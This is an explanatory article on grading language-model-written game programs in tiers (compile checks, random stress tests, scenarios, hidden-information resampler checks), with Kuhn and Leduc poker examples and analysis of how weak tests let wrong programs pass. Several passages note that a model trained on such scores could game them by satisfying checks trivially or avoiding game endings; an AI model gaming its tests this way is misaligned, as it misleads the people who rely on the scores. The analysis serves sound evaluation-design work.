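# Scoring generated programs in tiers: compile checks, random stress tests, rule checks and hidden-information checks

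## What does it mean to score a program in tiers?

Tiered scoring is a way of grading code that language models write. The grader runs each program through several groups of tests, called tiers, and scores each tier separately instead of giving one overall verdict. Each tier holds checks of one kind, and its score is the share of those checks that the program passes, from 0 to 1. The first tier covers basics such as whether the code compiles, and later tiers cover behaviour that depends on the task. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published example, a four-tier suite for programs that implement board and card games.

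A single pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show why a program failed. Serapio and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and many of its programs failed to compile only because they lacked an import, the line that loads a Python library. The researchers had to insert the missing lines automatically before they could learn anything else about the code. Under a single verdict, a program that gets every rule right but lacks one import gets the same grade as an empty file. A person reading the code would quickly spot the difference, but there is too much code to read. The evaluation alone covered 875 programs (25 for each of seven games from each of five models), and training requires a grade for every attempt the model makes.

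### The task: from rules to Python functions

The language model receives the rules of a game in plain English, the wording of the allowed actions and an example playthrough. It has to return Python functions that together run the game. Researchers call such a program a code world model, because an AI agent can try out moves in it before committing to one in the real game. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language agents, the main attraction of using code is that people can inspect, replay and verify a program independently of the model that wrote it.

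Kuhn poker is small enough to show what the functions do. The deck has three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, which the opponent does not see. Nobody sees the third card. Player one can check (pass) or bet one more chip. If she bets, player two must call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot). If she checks, player two can also check, or he can bet, and then she must call or fold. Unless somebody folds, both players show their cards and the higher card wins.

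Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through the deal in which player one gets the Jack and player two gets the Queen. If both check, player one loses one chip. If player one checks and player two bets, player one loses one chip by folding or two by calling.

The table below shows that deal just after player one checks. In the program, a state is a Python dictionary that describes the game at one moment, including the hidden cards, and an action is a short piece of text.

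| Function | What it returns | Result at this point in Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| `get_initial_state` | The state before any action | No cards dealt (the same at every point) |
| `get_legal_actions` | A list of allowed actions | Check, bet |
| `apply_action` | The new state after an action | After "bet": player one must call or fold |
| `get_current_player` | The number of the player to move, or −4 if the game is over | Player two |
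| `get_rewards` | Each player's payoff | 0 and 0, since the hand is still open |
| `get_observations` | A list with each player's view | Player one: Jack, check. Player two: Queen, check |
| `resample_history` | A full sequence of actions that fits one player's view | For player two: deal Jack, deal Queen, check; or deal King, deal Queen, check |

The prompt also requires a small function that returns a player's name, and it requires `apply_action` to return a new state without changing the old one. The last function in the table, the resampler, is required only for games with hidden information.

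### Hidden information and the resampler

The interface follows the conventions of OpenSpiel, a library of games for AI research that Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) released at DeepMind. Its basic unit is the history, the sequence of all actions since the start of the game. Card deals and dice rolls count as actions by a special player called chance, which acts with fixed probabilities. For example, "Deal Jack, deal Queen, check, bet, fold" is a complete history of one hand of Kuhn poker. With six possible deals and five ways the betting can go, the game has 30 complete histories.

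In a game of perfect information, such as chess, the player to move always knows which history she is in. Backgammon also has perfect information despite its randomness, because both players see the dice. Kuhn poker has imperfect information, because a player who holds the Queen cannot tell whether her opponent has the Jack or the King. An information set is a group of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets, one for each combination of three cards and two betting situations, and each set contains two histories.

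This matters because people use the finished program to choose moves. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method for doing this, uses the program to simulate many continuations of the game from the current state. It keeps average results for the moves it has tried and spends more simulations on the promising ones. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 simulations before each move.

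A chess search can start from the current board, but a Kuhn poker player does not know the full state, so the search has no single starting point. The version of the search for hidden information starts each simulation from a guessed full state that fits what the player has seen, then pools the results across the information set. A player who opens with the King would run some simulations against a Jack and others against a Queen. The resampler supplies these starting states. Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write this function as well, because computing the exact probabilities of the hidden possibilities can take exponentially long in the worst case.

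The resampler returns a list of actions, and replaying that list from the initial state must produce what the player saw, so the deal has to be one of the actions. A Gin Rummy program by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that Serapio and colleagues tested for comparison, shuffles the deck inside `get_initial_state` instead. Every fresh start then has a different deal, and no list of later actions can reproduce the hand the player held.

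### The four tiers

Every test needs an oracle, a source of right answers to compare against. The four tiers differ in their oracles as much as in what they check. The bugs in the last column are Kuhn poker examples, chosen so that the other three tiers would miss them.

| Tier | Question | Oracle | A bug that only this tier would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Static checks | Does the code compile and offer the right functions, with the right types of output? | The Python interpreter and the interface specification | `get_observations` returns a tuple where the specification requires a list |
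| 2. Random play | Does the program survive random legal actions without crashing or breaking basic properties? | Properties that every valid game program has | `apply_action` overwrites the old state, so a search that goes back to it finds it changed |
| 3. Scenarios | Do fixed sequences of actions lead to the right outcomes? | Expected outcomes that a strong language model wrote from the rules | The Jack beats the Queen at showdown |
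| 4. Information | Does the resampler return histories that fit what a player saw? | The program's own observations from a random playthrough | The resampler gives a King to a player who saw a Queen |

Only the third tier uses checks specific to the particular game. The first two use the same checks for every game, and the fourth compares the program with itself. A Kuhn poker program that ranks the cards backwards throughout could get full marks in tiers 1, 2 and 4, because it correctly implements a different game. Catching this kind of error therefore depends on the third tier's scenarios, and there are only roughly five per game.

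There is a strong case for giving hidden information its own tier, because a program can score perfectly on state changes and still get players' observations badly wrong. Aguilar Martín (2026) showed this in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, using a variant of tic-tac-toe in which a masking rule limits what the players see. He withheld that rule from the model writing the program. The resulting program matched the true game on every state change in the test but returned the correct observation in only 2% of sampled cases. The test missed the error because it compared only the states before and after each action, and neither includes a player's view. Because Aguilar Martín left the rule out on purpose, the experiment doesn't measure how often models make this mistake unprompted. The published fourth tier only partly fixes the problem, as it doesn't test whether a player's observations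 reveal cards she should not see.

The checks that take the least work come first, partly because a program has to load before it can be played. Static checks take one load and a few function calls. Random play takes 100 playthroughs in the evaluation, and the information tier takes another 100, plus a replay of each. Scenarios run quickly but take more work to prepare than the first two tiers, which need nothing new for each game. Someone has to produce new scenarios for every game, and those scenarios may be wrong.

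The order also makes the later scores easier to interpret. If a program crashes whenever a player folds, it will fail every scenario with a fold, and those failures don't show whether the model interpreted the rule correctly. When Serapio and colleagues use the suite for training, they therefore count the later tiers only if the program does well enough on the earlier ones.

### Where the design came from

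Earlier work scored generated programs against recorded runs of the real environments. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Merler and colleagues, 2024) introduced code world models and a benchmark of 18 simulated environments, mostly control and physics tasks. For most environments, the researchers recorded only ten runs, five of them with random actions. A program counted as correct if it reproduced every recorded step. Otherwise, they scored it by the fraction of its predictions that were right, with equal weight on the next state, the reward and whether the episode had ended. They then sent the score and examples of wrong predictions back to the language model for another try. They assumed that the environments were deterministic and fully observable, so their method would not have covered Kuhn poker, which is neither.

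Lehrach and colleagues added games with chance, opponents and hidden cards. They turned each step of five recorded playthroughs into automatic tests of the next state, observations, rewards and legal actions, and returned the error messages from failed tests to the language model. Connect Four took two model calls on average, while the program for Gin Rummy still did not pass after the full budget of 500.

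Their main method also needed recordings that included the hidden cards. For cases where nobody can see those cards, they tried a second version that dropped every test relying on hidden states. It kept only a check that the program ran without errors and a round-trip test, which goes from a player's observations to a guessed history and from that history back to observations. The fourth tier of the 2026 suite derives from this round-trip test.

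Recordings usually come from a working copy of the game. A newly invented game may not have one, and if it does, there may be little reason to have a model write another. Serapio and colleagues designed their suite to work without recordings from a reference program. They also wanted to train a small model to write a good program on the first attempt, rather than rely on long repair loops with large, expensive models. The suite therefore had to provide the training signal as well as the final evaluation. Without a reference program, it checks the rules less thoroughly, because a few scenarios cover far less than a step-by-step comparison with a correct program.

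The training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct program for each example prompt. Unlike the tests, this stage needs reference programs, which the researchers built with a much larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, and an older kind of repair loop.

The second stage is reinforcement learning from automatic checks, which papers usually call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes programs, the suite scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, eight in this case, and rewards each one by how it compares with the others. If the only grade were pass or fail and all eight programs failed, they would tie, and the model would learn nothing from the comparison. With partial credit, a program that gets only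 the showdown wrong can still score higher than one that crashes on the first bet.

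## What do compile checks and random stress tests establish?

A full score on the first tier means that a program loads and that most of its functions return the right kind of value when called once, at the start of the game. A full score on the second means that a few general properties held in a fixed number of random playthroughs. The pseudocode and sample programs that Serapio and colleagues published show how much a program can get wrong and still earn most of these points.

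### The seven static checks

The first tier consists of seven checks.

| Check | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Compilation | The code has no syntax errors |
| Required functions | The program defines all six functions on a list |
| `get_initial_state` | It returns a dictionary |
| `get_legal_actions` | It returns a list of strings |
| `get_rewards` | It returns a list of floats (decimal numbers) |
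| `get_observations` | It returns a list |
| `get_current_player` | It returns an integer |

Only the first check is static in the usual sense of examining code without running it. The second has to load the file, and the other five call the program's functions. A programmer can annotate a Python function as returning a list of strings, but Python ignores the annotation when the program runs, so the direct way to find out what the function returns is to call it. Generated code can loop forever when called, so in training, Serapio and colleagues give a program zero if its tests take longer than 60 seconds.

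Some mistakes cost far more than one check. A syntax error anywhere stops Python from loading the file, so all seven fail. In one published Gin Rummy program, the fine-tuned Qwen model wrote this list of legal actions:

`['Draw stock', 'Draw upcard', 'Action: ' + card for card in state['deck']]`

Python does not allow separate items and a loop inside the same brackets, so this one expression makes the whole program fail. A program that loads but lacks one of the six functions gets one point out of seven, because the pseudocode then marks the remaining five checks as failed without running them.

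A program can also pass most of these checks even if its game is unplayable. In Quadranto, two players move around a four-by-four board, and each sees only which quarter of the board the other is in. The fully trained Qwen model wrote a Quadranto program whose initial state has no `game_over` entry. `get_legal_actions` crashes when it looks up that entry, so nobody can make a first move. `get_rewards` crashes for a similar reason. If a crash counts as a failed check, the program still passes five of the seven checks.

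The tier never calls `apply_action`, the function that contains most of a game's rules. It also checks only the type of each answer, so functions that return fixed values of the right types would pass all seven checks. A strict type check can also fail a program that works. 0 and 0.0 have different types in Python, so a Kuhn poker program that counts chips in whole numbers could lose a point for returning `[0, 0]` as the rewards.

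### What adding the missing imports changes

Serapio and colleagues inserted missing imports before running any of these checks, because they wanted to test whether Qwen could write a valid game program and regarded missing imports as a matter of general Python skill. All four programs in their appendix, including the one by GPT-4o, open with the same block of import lines.

The prompt makes this mistake easy to make. It includes the definition `State = dict[str, Any]`, but Python recognises `Any` only after it is imported from the `typing` library. The prompt tells the model to import everything it uses but doesn't show this import. If the model copies the definition without adding the import, the program fails as soon as it loads, however good the game logic is.

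With the imports added, the scores measure the model's output after a repair, so someone who runs the raw output will see more failures than the scores imply. It is unclear how many more, because Serapio and colleagues say only that a "significant number" of the base model's programs had this problem. The repair can also hide a difference between models. If Qwen learned to write its own imports during training, the first tier would not show the improvement. And if the training reward uses the same repair, training does not reward the model for writing them. Adding the imports makes sense for a study of game logic, but readers who want to use the programs also need to know how many load without the repair.

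### Searching the code instead of running it

Browser games have no agreed set of functions for a validator to call, so validators must check them another way. *CreativeGame* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents write and revise these games and a two-stage validator checks them.

The first stage searches the source code for parts that a working game needs and takes less than 10 milliseconds. Ma and colleagues speak of nine checks but list eight:

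- The brackets balance.
- The code starts the game loop as well as defining it.
- The loop calls itself again for the next frame.
- The code obtains a canvas, the area of the page it draws on.
- Something listens for the player's input.
- The game starts when the page loads.
- The code calls a drawing function.
- The code updates the state of the game.

Each error takes 0.20 off the score and each warning 0.05, regardless of how much damage the mistake does. If an unbalanced bracket counts as an error, it lowers the score by 0.20, even though it can prevent the browser from running the script. In the first tier of the four-tier suite, the same mistake reduces the score to zero.

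The optional second stage opens the game in a browser without a visible window, waits for something to appear on the canvas, sends a few basic inputs and collects error messages. A game passes if it draws something and produces no errors. When a game fails validation, a repair agent receives the error messages and revises the code, and the validator runs again.

Ma and colleagues also halve the creativity reward of a game that fails. They argue that a language model cannot exploit this signal because the validator executes the code, but it does so only when the browser stage runs. Without browser automation, the system only searches the code for expected patterns, and a program can contain all of them and still not work. Even with the browser, a few inputs and an empty error log are weak evidence that a game works, since one that draws its opening screen and then ignores the player would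 pass.

### Playing at random

In the second of the four tiers, the test harness (the program that runs the tests) plays the game by repeatedly calling `get_legal_actions`, picking one of the actions at random and applying it. It runs 20 playthroughs in training and 100 in evaluation.

Fuzzing is a random stress test that feeds a program random input to see whether it breaks. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, named their random-character generator "fuzz". They tested 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX, and about a quarter to a third of those available on each version crashed or hung. They counted only crashes and hangs as faults, so a program that printed nonsense and exited normally passed.

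The other is property-based testing, which also checks the output. The programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool tries it on many random ones. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a tool of this kind for the language Haskell. One of its examples is that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. The tester can check this without knowing the right answer for any particular list, so the method is useful for a new game with no reference program. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out that the tool creates the inputs while the test runs, so nobody can fit the code to them in advance. In training, this means a model can't get the reward by memorising test cases, though it may still learn to satisfy the properties in some trivial way.

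Random playthroughs test a program less severely than Miller's random characters do, because every action comes from the program's own list of legal actions. The tier therefore tests no illegal moves, and no legal moves that the program has left off its list. For example, a Kuhn poker program that doesn't let anyone bet could pass the whole tier.

### The five properties

Serapio and colleagues describe five properties that must hold in every playthrough, so a single violation fails the check for that property. The bugs below are invented examples for Kuhn poker.

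| Property | A bug that breaks it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The program never crashes | `state["bets"][1]` when only one player has acted | The list has no second entry, so Python raises an error |
| An action leaves the old state unchanged | `new = state.copy()`, then `new["history"].append(action)` | Both states share one history list, so the action appears in the old state too |
| The same action in the same state gives the same result | `new["cards"][1] = random.choice("JQK")` after a bet | Player two's card can change whenever player one bets |
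| A finished game has no legal actions | `return ["check", "bet"]` without testing whether someone has folded | Play can continue after the hand is over |
| An unfinished game has at least one legal action | No case for a check followed by a bet | Player one should call or fold, but the list is empty |

The third property excludes chance events such as deals.

The second bug is easy to miss when reading code. In Python, `copy()` duplicates the outer dictionary but not the lists inside it. The Gin Rummy program with the syntax error also has this bug. It copies the state this way and then removes a card from the stock, which would also remove the card from the earlier state.

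The published check compares the old state only before and after `apply_action`, so it would miss changes made by other functions. In GPT-4o's Gin Rummy program, for example, `get_rewards` adds the winner's points to a running total in the state each time it is called, so calling it twice would count the points twice.

How much a violation matters depends on how the program is used. Aguilar Martín compared a generated tic-tac-toe program with the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions. The program was right about everything a search would use, but it still offered moves in 880 finished positions. He didn't count these as errors because a search never looks up the legal moves in a finished game. The second tier checks a property that this program would fail, and the failure would probably matter to a user who wanted to show the available moves on a screen.

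Serapio and colleagues are inconsistent about the number of checks. Their description lists five properties, but their results section mentions four tests, and their pseudocode tracks only four, omitting the requirement that an unfinished game has a legal action. The main evaluation evidently used all five, because every published average for a game is a multiple of 0.8%, including 65.6% and 78.4%. Each average covers 25 programs, so five checks give 125 results per game, and each result changes the average by 0.8 points. Four checks would give 100 results, and every average would be a whole percentage.

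A smaller experiment in the appendix, with five programs per game, reports averages such as 75% and 85%. These averages are possible with four checks per program, which give steps of 5 points, but not with five, which give steps of 4. The stress scores in the two experiments are therefore not directly comparable. For example, a program that fails only the crash check gets 80% with five checks and 75% with four.

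None of the five properties requires a game to end. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) lists unreachable endings among the silent bugs of generated game engines, and its tests check that playthroughs finish. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also test for this in *GameSmith*, and they check that one player's gain equals the other's loss. Both checks are easy to add, although the second applies only to zero-sum games.

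*GameSmith* also shows that some of this testing is avoidable. Its language model fills in only the parts specific to each game, such as which moves are legal and who has won. Code that the model cannot change assigns the rewards and builds each player's view. This rules out whole classes of bugs but limits the system to games that fit one of three templates.

### How often a bug escapes

Suppose a bug shows up in a share r of random playthroughs. One playthrough misses it with probability 1 − r. If the playthroughs are independent, all N of them miss it with probability

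(1 − r)^N.

If a bug appears in 1% of playthroughs, the chance that it appears in none of the 20 playthroughs used in training is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For the 100 playthroughs used in evaluation, the chance is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Share of playthroughs that show the bug | Chance of escaping 20 | Chance of escaping 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
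| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

Twenty playthroughs have an even chance of exposing a bug that appears in 3.4% of them. With 100 playthroughs, the same chance applies to a bug that appears in 0.7%. It takes 299 playthroughs to have a 95% chance of exposing a bug that appears in 1%.

Random stress tests almost always catch common bugs. GPT-4o's Gin Rummy program stores a ten as the letter T and crashes when trying to convert that letter to a number. It crashes on the first turn whenever player one's opening hand contains a ten, which happens in 59% of deals. The chance that 20 playthroughs all avoid the crash is less than one in 40 million.

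Some evidence suggests that random tests mostly find bugs of this common kind. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) planted small artificial errors in 40 projects and ran the projects' own tests. Of the errors that property-based tests caught, 76% turned up within the first 20 random inputs. Tests for crashes and for wrong types were among the most effective. These results support a quick first pass during training. But the 76% leaves out errors that no test caught, so it doesn't measure how many rare bugs remained.

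The same formula gives an upper limit on r when every playthrough is clean. A bug with share r produces N clean playthroughs with probability (1 − r)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^N = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

After 20 clean playthroughs the bound is about 14%, and after 100 it is about 3%. A program that breaks a property more often than that would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. For N playthroughs the bound is roughly 3/N, which gives 15% and 3%. This approximation comes from a more general bound that Aguilar Martín uses, ln(1/δ)/N, where δ is the accepted risk of error. When δ is 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3.

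So a program that crashes in one game out of ten can still get a perfect stress score in training. The bound also covers only the properties that the harness checks, which don't include the rules.

### Why random play misses deep positions

The calculation assumes that each playthrough uses fresh random choices and that the program behaves the same way every time. Replaying the same 20 games with the same random seed adds nothing to N. Re-running old playthroughs after a repair doesn't add to N either, as Aguilar Martín points out about repair loops that keep checking against one sample. A program that keeps data in a global variable can break the second assumption, because one playthrough can then affect the next.

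The larger problem is that r describes random play, and people want the program for skilled play. In Kuhn poker the difference is small. A bug might appear only when player one holds the King, player two holds the Queen, and the betting goes check, bet, call. The deal has probability 1/6 and the three random choices have probability 1/8, so r is 1/48, or about 2%. Testers would miss the bug 66% of the time with 20 playthroughs and 12% of the time with 100. No complete history is rarer, and there are only 30, so a tester could run them all.

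The chance of reaching a particular position at random shrinks quickly in longer games. If only one sequence of ten moves leads to a position, and each move is one of three options, a random playthrough follows that sequence once in 59,049 attempts on average. Random players also tend to end games early by blundering. In a small chess variant that stops after 100 moves, counting both players, Aguilar Martín found that only 3% of random games reached the limit, compared with 43% of games between two search programs. A crash that occurred only at the limit would have a 54% chance of going undetected in 20 random playthroughs, yet it would interrupt 43% of the games between search programs. Random playthroughs can fail to reveal a missing rule for the same reason, and the user then loses games because of it.

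Longer random tests catch more faults, up to a point. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzle games for AI agents, describes much longer tests of its environments, with one random sweep of up to 50,000 steps and two of 1,000,000. At that length, random play starts to expose rare crashes and faulty state changes. But to pass one of the million-step sweeps, a game must also keep random play from beating any level beyond the tutorials, so random play from the start cannot get past the first of those levels. The final sweep covers all the levels.

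A test can also start from the position of interest. *GameGen-Verifier* (2026) constructs a chosen state, inserts it into the running game and performs a short series of actions from there. This reaches deep positions directly, but it takes more work than random play because a person or model must choose the positions and write them in each program's own state format.

### Vacuous passes

Some checks pass because the situation they test never arises. In Gin Rummy, a player can end the round by knocking if the cards in her hand that don't belong to a set or run add up to ten points or less. GPT-4o's program adds up all the cards in her hand instead. At that stage she holds eleven cards, each worth at least one point, so the total is always above ten and knocking is never legal. The program has no other way to end a round, so no game ever finishes. The check that a finished game has no legal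 actions therefore passes in every playthrough because there is no finished game to test.

Crashes can have the same effect. The Quadranto program described earlier crashes before anyone can move, so the harness never applies an action and has no altered state to detect or repeated action to compare. The pseudocode counts a property as satisfied unless some playthrough breaks it, which suggests that this program fails the crash check and passes the rest. With five checks, its stress score would be 80%, so even a program that does nothing could score well.

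Claessen and Hughes had the same problem in 2000. They tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list, using random lists and keeping only those that happened to be sorted. All 100 tests passed. But short random lists are far more likely to be sorted than long ones, and 43% of the tests had inserted an item into an empty list. In a similar run, 19 tests used a list with more than one element. They considered that fairly strong evidence that the function worked, but they worried that very short lists dominated. Only one test used a list of five elements, the longest that came up, so the tests could easily have missed a bug that needs a list of that length.

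Claessen and Hughes addressed this by making QuickCheck report what it had tested. It can label trivial cases and print their share next to the result, or show how the inputs were distributed. If it can't find 100 inputs that meet a property's condition, it reports how many it found. They preferred to generate sorted lists directly, much as *GameGen-Verifier* constructs the states it needs.

Developers still have to work to find out how well random inputs exercised their program, which Goldstein, Tao and colleagues (2024) call a "sizable gulf of evaluation" in property-based testing. Language models that write tests need to check this too. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) has a model look for bugs in Python libraries and instructs it to check whether a test uses only trivial inputs.

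For generated games, a few counts would expose most vacuous passes.

| Property | What to report |
|---|---|
| The program never crashes | Length of the playthroughs and the share that reached an ending |
| An action leaves the old state unchanged | Number of actions applied, and how many different ones |
| The same action gives the same result | Number of actions repeated from the same state, excluding chance events |
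| A finished game has no legal actions | Number of finished games and the different endings reached |
| An unfinished game has a legal action | Number of different unfinished states visited |

The harness already has most of this information. Li and colleagues collect statistics on random play for each generated game, but use them to find duplicates. Serapio and colleagues' prompts list the allowed action names for each game, so the harness could report any that never came up. That would reveal the Gin Rummy program in which nobody can knock and the Kuhn poker program in which nobody can bet.

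A check with no cases should then count as failed. If the tester left it out of the average, a program that never ends would be scored on one fewer check than a program that ends correctly, which in training would reward the model for avoiding endings. A game with a very rare ending might fail unfairly under this rule, but the tester could see why from the counts and add longer playthroughs or start some near the end.

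The counts also give the correct N for the upper bound. If only 5 of 100 clean playthroughs reached an ending, then N is 5 for any question about endings. The formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, so the program could still mishandle almost half of the games that finish.

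## How can a program's rules be checked when no reference version exists?

Counts like these measure how much of a program random play has exercised, but not whether the program implements the intended game. To check whether the right player wins a showdown, a tester needs an oracle, meaning a source for the correct result, and a newly invented game may not come with one. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

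### Four kinds of oracle

The main options run from strong but expensive to weak but cheap.

| Oracle | What the tester needs | What a full score shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive comparison with a reference program | A correct program and a small game | The two programs agree in every reachable position | Only mistakes in the reference program |
| Recorded play | Logs from a working copy of the game | The program reproduces every recorded step | Rules that never came up in the logs |
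| Hand-written tests | A person who knows the rules and has time to write code | The program is right in the situations the person chose | Situations the person didn't think of |
| Model-written scenarios | The rules in plain English and a strong language model | The program matches the model's answers in a few situations | Most situations, and any rule the model misread |

Aguilar Martín's exhaustive comparison was possible because tic-tac-toe has so few positions. Chess has too many positions to check every one, so even a tester with a reference chess program would have to compare the generated program with it on a sample and could miss rare bugs.

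A mathematical proof only shows that a program meets its written specification, which may itself be incomplete. *VeriContest* (2026) is a benchmark of competition problems whose reference programs have formal proofs. Its developers tested the specifications by feeding them outputs known to be wrong. One problem asks for the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, with −1 meaning "not found". The specification accepted −9 and −8 as an answer because it didn't rule out other negative positions.

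Serapio and colleagues used stronger checks on their own reference programs than on the models' programs. They scored the models' programs with the four-tier suite alone. For the reference programs, they ran both the suite and tests adapted from OpenSpiel or, for invented games, tests they wrote themselves.

### Scoring against recorded play

In symbols, the score that Dainese and colleagues gave a program for matching recorded play is:

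A = (1/N) × Σ (s + r + d) / 3

N is the number of recorded steps. For each step, s is 1 if the program got the next state right and 0 if it didn't, and r and d are defined the same way for the reward and the end of the episode.

The equal weights can make a program look better than it is. Suppose a recorded game lasts 40 moves and gives a reward only at the end. A program that always predicts a reward of zero and an unfinished game gets both right on 39 of the 40 steps. Even if it gets every next state wrong, it scores 39/40 × 2/3, or 65%. This does little harm in a repair loop that aims for 100%, but readers would take a final grade of 65% to mean that the program has most of the rules right.

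A program can also leave out a rule that never came up in the recordings and still score 100%. For most environments, the recordings contained only random play and mediocre play that had reached a minimum score. Dainese and colleagues didn't try to cover every kind of state because they wanted to show that little data was enough.

Comparing whole states also requires both states to be in the same format. If the recording stores a board as a list of rows and the program stores it as a dictionary of squares, every next state will look wrong unless someone converts one format into the other.

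### Replaying short scenarios

Scenarios need no recordings and avoid the format problem. A strong language model writes them from the rules. Serapio and colleagues wanted them to cover both ordinary play and boundary cases, such as wins, draws at a turn limit and illegal actions.

To score a program, the test harness calls `get_initial_state` and applies the scenario's actions in order. It then checks whether the game is over, whose turn it is, whether each player's reward is positive, negative or zero, and who won. A scenario passes only if all of these match the expected outcome.

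The number of scenarios varies by game. The published examples include six scenarios for Leduc poker, which is a training game, and seven for generalized tic-tac-toe. The evaluation scores are consistent with seven scenarios for generalized tic-tac-toe and five for each of the other six games evaluated.

Leduc poker is slightly larger than Kuhn poker. The deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player gets one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns over a public card, and a second round of betting follows. At the showdown, a player whose private card matches the public card wins with a pair. Otherwise the higher private card wins. Generalized tic-tac-toe uses a larger board, and a player needs four in a row to win.

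| Scenario | Actions | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc: a pair wins | Deal King, deal Jack, call, call, deal King, call, call | Player one wins |
| Leduc: a fold after the public card | Deal King, deal Queen, call, call, deal Jack, call, raise, fold | Player two wins |
| Tic-tac-toe: three in a row | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), (0,2) | Player two to move |

In the pair scenario, player one has a King and player two has a Jack. Both players call (a call here can also be a check), and the public card is another King. After two more calls, the hand should end with a positive reward for player one and a negative reward for player two.

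The fold scenario checks that a player who folds loses, whatever the cards. Player one has the better card but folds to a raise, so player two should win with a Queen. A program that always compares the cards at the end would fail.

The tic-tac-toe scenario is a good test because it checks for a likely mistake. Player one has just taken a third square in the top row, which would win ordinary tic-tac-toe. A language model that defaults to the ordinary rules will write a program that ends the game here.

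### Wrong programs that pass

The following function decides who wins a showdown in Leduc poker. It returns 0 for player one, 1 for player two and `None` for a tie.

```python
def showdown_winner(card_one, card_two, public_card):
    strength = {"J": 1, "Q": 2, "K": 3}
    if strength[card_one] == strength[card_two]:
        return None
    return 0 if strength[card_one] > strength[card_two] else 1
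```

The function never uses the public card, so it ignores pairs. A program with this bug can still pass all six published Leduc scenarios because only two reach a showdown, and in both, player one holds a King against a Jack. Even the scenario meant to test pairs gives the pair to the player who already has the higher card.

If nobody folded, this bug would make the program name the wrong winner in 20% of hands, because one player has a pair in 40% of deals and half of those pairs belong to the player with the lower card. A cruder program that gives player one every showdown would also pass all six scenarios, but it would be wrong in 60% of hands.

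| Wrong program | Why it passes | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc: ignores pairs | The only pair belongs to the player with the higher card | Jack against King with a public Jack |
| Leduc: player one wins every showdown | Player one should win both showdowns in the table | Jack against King with a public Queen |
| Leduc: the winner always gets one chip | The harness checks only the sign of the reward | Comparing the amounts |
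| Tic-tac-toe: recognises only one diagonal direction | The only diagonal win starts at the top left | A diagonal win that starts at the top right |

None of these bugs violates the general properties from the second tier. The third would be especially harmful in a search, because a player deciding whether to call needs to know how much she could lose. The scenario checks also don't cover `get_legal_actions`, so a program that handles a raise correctly but never lists it as a legal action could pass.

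Most of these gaps are easy to close. Three need one extra scenario each, and the other needs a stricter comparison. The published tables also include no draw or illegal action, although the researchers listed both among the cases they aimed to cover.

A program that implements the rules correctly can also fail. Each of the six Leduc poker scenarios begins by dealing two cards as separate actions with fixed names, so a correct program that deals both cards in one action would fail all six.

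### Starting from the position to be tested

A scenario has to include the moves that lead to the situation it tests. To test a draw after 100 moves, the model writing the scenario has to produce 100 legal moves without ending the game early. *GameGen-Verifier* avoids this by setting up the situation directly. It checks browser games against written specifications, using what its developers call keypoints.

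A keypoint consists of a starting state, a short series of actions and an expected result. For example, the boss has one health point left, the player hits it, and the next level should open. A language-model agent writes the keypoints from the specification, then reads the game's source code to find the variables it has to set. For each test, it launches a separate copy of the game, sets those variables and performs the actions. A model that can interpret images judges the result from screenshots and logs, with help from coded checks where possible.

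If a keypoint fails, the requirement it covers and any requirements that depend on that one also fail. All other requirements pass by default. A requirement can therefore pass because its keypoints were poor, much like the vacuous passes in random play.

The developers tested the method on 100 games that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote from specifications. Three expert reviewers played each game and decided by majority vote which requirements it met. The developers also tested an agent that had to play each game and judge every requirement. These are the results with OpenAI's Codex as the underlying agent.

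| | *GameGen-Verifier* | Playing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reviewers | 92.2% | 58.8% |
| Share of its passes that the reviewers also passed | 91.2% | 96.8% |
| Share of the reviewers' passes that it also passed | 100% | 48.4% |
| Average time | 443 seconds | 7,356 seconds |

The playing agent was more reliable when it did pass a requirement. It had trouble reaching the situations it needed to test, and any requirement it did not verify counted as a disagreement.

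The 92.2% agreement looks less impressive because most requirements were met. The published rates imply that the reviewers passed roughly 80% of all requirements, so a verifier that passed everything would have agreed with them about 80% of the time. The rates also imply that *GameGen-Verifier* passed between a third and a half of the requirements that the reviewers had failed. The 100% in the third row means that it never failed a requirement that the reviewers had passed. A failure is therefore strong evidence of a bug, while a pass is much weaker evidence that the game is right.

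### How many wrong programs pass machine-made tests?

Serapio and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may be wrong or incomplete. The best figures on how often machine-made tests have these problems come from programming competitions, where a program reads an input and prints an answer. Official judging sites have thorough hidden tests, so researchers can compare the results of machine-made tests with trustworthy results.

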